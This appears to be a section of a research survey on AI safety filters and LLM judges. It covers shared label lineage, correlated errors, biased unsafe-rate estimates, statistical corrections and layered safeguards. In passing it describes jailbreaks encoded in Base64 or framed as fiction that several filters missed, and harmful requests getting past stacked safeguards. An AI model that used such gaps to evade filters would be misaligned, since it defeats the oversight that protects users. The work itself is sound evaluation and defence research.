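Removing only the model votes lowered F1 on WildGuard's own response test from 0.753 to 0.511. Much of that drop probably comes from polite refusals, which a single label for the whole conversation wrongly marks as unsafe, so the drop is not evidence that the NVIDIA filter learned WildGuard's particular mistakes. However, the finished filter scored 0.757 on that test and WildGuard scored 0.754, and these close scores can't count as two independent systems reaching the same answer.

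WildGuard's labels in turn come largely from OpenAI's models. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the synthetic responses and OpenAI's moderation API to label prompts from real users. On 500 items they checked, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human annotators on 92% of prompt labels but only 82% of response labels. A filter that learned GPT-4's response labels perfectly would therefore disagree with those annotators on almost a fifth of them.

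People labelled WildGuard's test set. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on it and inspected the items where GPT-4 and the annotators differed. This inspection may well have corrected mistakes by the annotators, but it could not reveal any that GPT-4 also made.

People who reuse a dataset can lose track of where its labels came from. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.766 between GPT-5-Nano and what it calls the human labels of 11,708 prompt–response pairs in WildGuard's dataset. But the human-labelled part of that dataset contains only 1,725 pairs. The rest must come from the training part, whose labelling relied on GPT-4, so the kappa mostly measures how well one OpenAI model agrees with another.

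WildGuard's data also went into PolyGuard, a guardrail for 17 languages that is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD dataset. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o label WildGuard's English examples. They used WildGuard's existing labels and a larger Llama model to settle conflicts, then copied the final labels to machine translations in the other 16 languages. One wrong English label could therefore become 17 wrong training examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) trained its multilingual filter on 1,055,192 responses from PolyGuard's data. A company that ran WildGuard, PolyGuard and this version of HaloGuard together would have filters from three separate projects, all trained partly on data derived from the same labelled examples.

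Filters can also inherit model weights from other filters. NVIDIA built an earlier guardrail, Aegis Guard, by further training Llama Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that the two behave very similarly.

Some filters fall outside this family. The Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on the labels for Qwen3Guard, with a small human-labelled set as a reference, and then used another Qwen model to correct them. Qwen3Guard's mistakes may well resemble those of other Qwen models, but none of its labels came from WildGuard or GPT-4. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), human annotators labelled 7,000 prompt–response pairs for IBM's filter, although early versions of the filter then labelled further examples. Many of the prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with AI assistants. *TRACE* lists the same collection among the training data of Llama Guard 1 to 3 and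 ShieldGemma, and WildGuard uses some of it. Sharing prompts is a weaker connection than sharing labels, because two teams can judge the same prompt differently.

Filters with no common ancestry can also make the same errors, because some texts are hard to classify. *TRACE* includes prompts that attackers had encoded, for instance in Base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Alibaba's Octopus filter come from three developers and use three different base models, but all had an F1 of zero on these prompts. This means they agreed on every unsafe prompt in the set because they all missed it.

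### Correlated errors among language models

The labels' shared origins make shared errors likely, but don't show how often they occur. Researchers have measured shared errors among LLM judges by recording whether each judge was right or wrong on each item, then calculating the correlation between two judges' records. A correlation of 0 means that the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items.

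The average correlation ρ among n judges is often converted into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from sample to sample as the panel's does. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping.

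| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven families | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 10 judges (five small open models, two prompts each) | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Same | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
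| The same three models | Choosing between answers in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 21 configurations | Product attributes | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |

Correlated errors make unanimous verdicts less reliable. In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If judges as accurate as these made independent errors, a unanimous label would almost never be wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and other ways of weighting the votes, but these recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers.

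More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, the three leading models were right on 91% to 93% of the ordinary pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier comparison of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions, also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two of its models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Models may therefore share a common ancestry more often than published documentation suggests.

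Using judges from different developers makes them only somewhat more independent. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models was about the same whether or not they had the same developer. The lowest correlation in their comparison, 0.07, was between leading models and small open ones.

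The safety dataset allows a rough test of the three-filter formula. If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree on 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the items. A correlation of 0.60 therefore removes 60% of the disagreement that independent judges would have. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong on 29% of the pairs on average, so at that correlation any two of them should have disagreed on about 16%. Anyone who estimated their error rate from that disagreement and assumed independence would get about 9%, less than a third of the measured rate.

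However, if a *reference label* is wrong and every judge is right, these measurements count a shared error. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the ten judges built from small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the items. A few bad labels matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8%. At a correlation of 0.56, two such judges share errors on roughly 5% of items, so if 3% of the labels were mistaken, these could account for more than half of the shared errors. On the safety dataset, some of the 29% may likewise be cases where a reasonable person would side with the models. Kohli's reference labels are the majority vote of 100 annotators, which makes careless labels less of a concern, but people disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items.

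None of these studies measured the correlation between dedicated guardrails. Bin Safi's experiment is closer to the subject because its models judged responses to harmful requests. Of the 128 answers that Gemini classed as compliant, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B recognised none, Gemma 2 9B recognised 5 and Qwen3 8B recognised 42. These four models, each from a different company, mostly labelled the missed answers evasive, probably because the jailbreaks presented harmful instructions as fiction or history, and the grading rules listed fiction and educational overviews as typical forms of evasion. Giving models the same instructions can therefore lead them to make the same errors, even when their training data differ.

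The evidence is strong enough to reject the default assumption that guardrails make errors independently, but it doesn't give a value for s. Estimating s would require data on which texts each of several guardrails misclassifies. The texts would need trustworthy labels and would have to include those on which all the guardrails agree.

### When filters follow different policies

All of this assumes that each text has one correct verdict. The strongest objection is that guardrails have different policies, so two of them may disagree without either being wrong. The Qwen Team similarly attributes conflicting interpretations of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" to differences in policy.

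Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's endpoint disagreed on at least 26% of the counselling transcripts that Kim and colleagues studied. If both were judged by a single standard, their average error would be at least 13%. But most of the gap came from Llama Guard's category for specialised advice, so both filters could have applied their own policies almost perfectly.

The relation can take this into account. Suppose the two policies require different verdicts on a share q of the texts. Two filters that followed their own policies without error would disagree on exactly those texts. Any further disagreement requires a mistake by at least one filter, so

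average error ≥ (disagreement − q) / 2

where each filter's error is now measured against its own policy. If two filters disagree on 8% of texts and their policies differ on 5%, the floor drops from 4% to 1.5%. If the policies differ on 8% or more, disagreement reveals nothing about error. Few studies report q, because measuring it requires someone to apply both policies correctly to the same texts.

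The objection is a good answer to anyone who treats every disagreement as a malfunction. It is less useful to a company choosing a filter, which wants to know how well each candidate enforces the company's own policy. The original floor applies in full when filters are judged against that one policy, even if a filter correctly followed someone else's rules. *Regime-Conditional Verification* similarly bases its tests on what one deployer considers unsafe. Its written rubric includes a rule against responses that commit to assisting with a harmful request, and GPT-5-Nano applies the rubric to produce the reference labels.

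Filters also disagree when they have the same policy, so differences in policy can't explain all disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to both Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4 Scout, and the two disagreed on at least 37% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Whenever they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong by Bluesky's policy, so their average error rate across all the labelled posts was at least 18%.

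That conclusion still holds only if the policy determines a verdict for every post. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave opposite verdicts on the post about punching Nazis, and a different rule in Bluesky's policy supports each verdict. Until someone decides which rule takes priority, neither verdict is an error, so such posts belong in q even though both models followed the same policy.

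## What follows for scoring safety tests and combining filters?

When a filter scores a safety test, its errors become part of the published result. The benefit a company gets from running two filters together depends on which errors the filters share.

### One model, two unsafe rates

Suppose a model gives 700 answers in a safety test and 100 of them are unsafe, a true rate of 14.3%. Filter X catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It flags 80 unsafe and 60 safe answers, so it reports a rate of 20%. Filter Y catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, so it flags 60 unsafe and 30 safe answers and reports 12.9%. Someone who read these rates in separate papers would probably think they described different models.

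Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Filter X therefore reports an unsafe rate of 10% even for a model that never gives an unsafe answer. It overstates true rates below one third and understates those above. For filter Y, the dividing line is 11%. Both filters also shrink the differences between models. A true gap of 10 percentage points shows up as 7 points with filter X and 5.5 with filter Y.

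Using the same filter for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the filter may make different errors on different models' answers. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give unsafe answers half the time, and the filter acting as judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. For one system, the judge catches 76% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the reported unsafe rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

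A safety test's score also depends on how the test counts responses. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one figure effectively counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the other figure used a single response. Checking more responses gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 392 safe responses 98% of the time.

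### Six judges on the same conversations

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SHALLOWDEFEND* how large the effect can be. They compared ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests in longer conversations, and scored the results with six judges, two of them guardrails. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that each judge labelled unsafe. The first column of figures is for the original model on the CoSafe benchmark. The others are for the model after safety training, tested on conversations based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The training was either ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies or X-Boundary, which changes the model's internal representations.

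| Judge | CoSafe, original model | AdvBench, fine-tuned | AdvBench, X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.6% | 18.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.4% | 22.7% | 2.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.9% | 25.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.1% | 30.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 9.9% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.6% | 7.2% | 19.6% |

On CoSafe, the highest rate is 22 times the lowest. On AdvBench, the judges disagree about which training method works better. Four rate X-Boundary far safer than fine-tuning, but both guardrails rate it less safe. This may be because guardrails check for unsafe content of any kind, whereas the StrongREJECT and HarmBench classifiers check for compliance with the harmful request.

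Each judge's strictness also varies by dataset. Qwen3Guard gives the second-lowest rate on CoSafe and the highest on AdvBench, so a fixed adjustment for its strictness would be wrong on at least one of them.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods they compared against change order between judges, but consider the ranking essentially unchanged. That is fair for their own best method, which did well under all six judges. Trends can also hold when the filter changes, as they did in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark. But a researcher who had scored fine-tuning and X-Boundary with only one judge could not have known that another judge would reverse the result.

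### Correcting for known error rates

Anyone who knows a filter's catch rate and false-positive rate can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For filter X it gives (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%. For filter Y it gives (0.1286 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), which is also 14.3%.

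*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for LLM judges. It needs a calibration set, which is a sample of texts labelled by both people and the judge. The texts that people call unsafe give the catch rate, and those they call safe give the false-positive rate. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled texts give a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. However, the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can only extend upwards. For Filter X, the paper's interval formula would give a wider interval, about ±6.3 points with 200 randomly chosen labels, even if the filter has scored a very large number of answers.

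If people are going to label 200 random answers anyway, they could ignore the filter and count the unsafe ones. The margin would be ±4.8 points, which in this case is more precise than correcting the filter's estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is the better use of the labels. At a true unsafe rate of 14.3%, a filter that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers has to be right about 91% of the time for the correction to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

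A third option combines the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the human count and uses the filter only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the whole test − flag rate in the sample)

If the random sample contains unusually few flagged answers, the estimate goes up. The weight λ is larger when the filter's verdicts correlate strongly with the human labels. With filter X and 200 labels, the margin falls to about ±3.8 points.

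This makes PPI++ the better choice when people can label a random sample of the test itself. The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful when the labels come from an earlier set with a different share of unsafe texts. Lee and colleagues show that the standard sample-based adjustment is then biased, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate is not, as long as the filter's error rates are the same on both sets. In that case, researchers can also choose how many safe and unsafe texts to label. For filter X, the paper's rule of thumb is to label nearly three safe texts for every unsafe one, because most answers in the test are safe and uncertainty about false positives matters most.

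### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. If the two rates are equal, a flag carries no information about the text and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes this case in its derivation. The closer the two rates are, the more the formula magnifies errors in the reported rate. A one-point error grows to 1.4 points with filter X, but to ten points if the two rates differ by only 0.1.

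The correction can produce impossible results when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study had only three human labels to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

The correction also doesn't help when the filter flags nothing. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge found no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. Putting a reported rate of zero into the formula gives zero or less, whatever the catch rate. The paper also warns that its other corrected figures are only rough, because it measured the judge's catch rate per type of defect but reported defects per turn of conversation.

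A more common danger is applying error rates measured on one set of texts to another. Suppose filter X wrongly flags 10% of one model's safe answers but 20% of a second model's, and both models have a true unsafe rate of 14.3%. The filter flags 20% of the first model's answers and 28.6% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 14.3% and 26.5%. The correction therefore widens the false gap between the models from 8.6 points to 12.2.

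Fiedler found a real case in which this reversed a result. LLM judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's catch rate and its false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting the comparison with the same calibration for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Labelling some answers from every model in the comparison fixes this, but loses much of the labour saved by reusing a calibration.

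Researchers can at least state the assumptions they make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and used 164 labelled pairs to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs came from two human reviewers, but none of the labelled ones did. The paper calls it "a plausible but untested assumption" that GPT-5.4's error rates carry over to those pairs.

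### Three ways to combine two filters

Filters A and B each flag 100 of 1,000 texts, 60 of them in common. An application that runs both needs a rule for the 80 texts that only one of them flags. It can block a text if either filter flags it, block it only if both do, or have people decide those 80 cases.

The errors each rule makes depend on which texts are harmful. Suppose 70 texts are harmful: 50 of the 60 that both filters flag, 12 of the 80 on which the filters disagree, and 8 of the 860 that both filters pass. Suppose also that the human reviewers are always right.

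| Rule | Texts blocked | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 140 | 8 | 78 | 0 |
| Block if both filters flag | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| People decide disputed texts | 72 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

Blocking a text when either filter flags it catches 12 more harmful texts than blocking only when both do, but it also blocks 68 more harmless ones. Blocking on either flag is better only if missing a harmful text is at least 5.7 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

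Human review has the fewest errors in the table, but it takes time and money. At these rates, a service with a million messages a day would have to review 80,000 of them. At 30 seconds each, that is about 670 hours of work every day, and users would have to wait for a decision.

Every rule also leaves the same 18 errors, because both filters pass 8 harmful texts and flag 10 harmless ones. Reviewers never see these texts because the filters agree on them. Moving some reviews to randomly chosen texts on which the filters agree would give reviewers a chance to catch these errors, but an automatic rule would then have to settle some of the disputes.

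### What a third filter adds

With three filters, an application can follow the majority. If each filter is wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two filters are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting thus reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three filters are wrong on the same texts, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and two of the filters are a waste of money. Voting can even raise the error rate to 15%, although each filter is wrong on only 10% of texts, if exactly two of the three filters are wrong whenever an error occurs.

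Real filters probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three are wrong on the same 6% of texts and make the rest of their errors independently. The majority is then wrong on about 6.5% of texts, so voting reduces errors by roughly half as much as it would if all errors were independent. The correlation between any two filters' errors would be about 0.57, within the range Hossain and colleagues measured between leading LLM judges.

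### Diversity among layered safeguards

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how much the failures of layered safeguards overlap, using seven safeguards and 100 harmful requests. The main measurements were repeated three times. One safeguard was a guardrail with 8 billion parameters. Most of the others worked quite differently, for instance by reading the protected model's internal activations or adding an instruction to refuse.

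They distinguish three things that researchers might mean by safeguards failing together:

- The same harmful *requests* get past both safeguards, each tested separately with prompts suited to it.
- The same *prompt* gets past both safeguards.
- A prompt gets past the whole *assembled system*.

None of these can substitute for another. For example, two safeguards may both fail on a request even though each catches every prompt the other misses.

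For two safeguards that receive the same prompt, the share of prompts that get past both is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each one alone, and φ is the correlation between their records of failure. If each lets through 10%, both let through 1% when φ is 0 and 5.5% when φ is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set a baseline for interpreting the correlations between requests by running the same test repeatedly on the model with no safeguard. The runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards must exceed this figure before anyone can attribute their shared failures to the safeguards themselves. The 15 pairs that did not include the guardrail had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is far too little to be meaningful given the uncertainty.

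The safeguards' failures were strongly correlated, mostly because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model answered each request reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second model, which refused far more often, the same adjustment removed only about a third of the correlation, and the baseline varied too much to be useful.

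The test with shared prompts shows how a correlation can mislead. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both passed on whatever the model produced. Without the unprotected model for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the two safeguards had the same blind spot.

Testing safeguards one at a time also made the complete system look better than it was. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when tested alone.

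| System | Predicted failures | Measured failures | Failures of the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guardrail | 47% | 57% | 65% |

The six-layer system outperformed its best layer, but by less than half the margin predicted from separate tests. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member alone. When all seven safeguards were combined, the guardrail provided nearly all the protection. However, the share that the guardrail itself let through was 3% in the main tests and 19% in a second series that used a different method of generating prompts.

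The safeguards affected harmless requests more. Without any safeguards, the model refused 8% of them. If the seven-layer system refused every request that at least one safeguard refused alone, and no others, it would refuse 60%. It actually refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to two safeguards that change what the model receives or generates, and so affect the layers after them.

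Two ordinary guardrails that read the same unaltered text and only return a verdict can't interact in this way. If an application blocks whatever either one flags, it blocks exactly the texts that at least one flagged in separate tests. The extra refusals are therefore a concern for mixed systems, not for a simple pair of filters. The study had only one guardrail, so it couldn't measure how much two guardrails' errors overlap. Its failure rates also came from an LLM grader. When one of the researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult responses, the grader had caught only 69% of those the researcher considered harmful.

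### Checking filters on one's own traffic

A filter's error rates vary from one set of texts to another, so a company should have people label a sample of its own traffic.

Scoring a safety test first requires a written policy and a decision about whose judgement settles the unclear cases. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, examined ten questions about political activities that a safety test treated as harmful under OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one question, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A filter that applied the policy correctly would therefore disagree with the test.

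The policy should also cover outputs that are not verdicts. The grader in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and most of those 240 were harmful. Counting the unscored responses as safe would have lowered the measured failure rate of most safeguards by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Because harmful texts are rare, it makes sense to sample separately from the texts that both filters flag, those only one flags, and those both pass. Suppose a company has 100,000 messages, divided in the same proportions as for filters A and B, and people label 600 of the 86,000 that both filters passed. If 3 of the 600 are harmful, then an estimated 430 harmful messages got past both filters. The 95% interval runs from about 90 to 1,260, so even 600 labels give only a rough estimate of how many harmful messages both filters miss.

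To compare models, researchers should score the same answers with at least two filters and publish each filter's rate separately. An average would hide a reversal like the one between X-Boundary and fine-tuning. If the filters rank the models differently, people can label a random sample of answers from each model, which shows how often that model is unsafe and how each filter errs on its answers.
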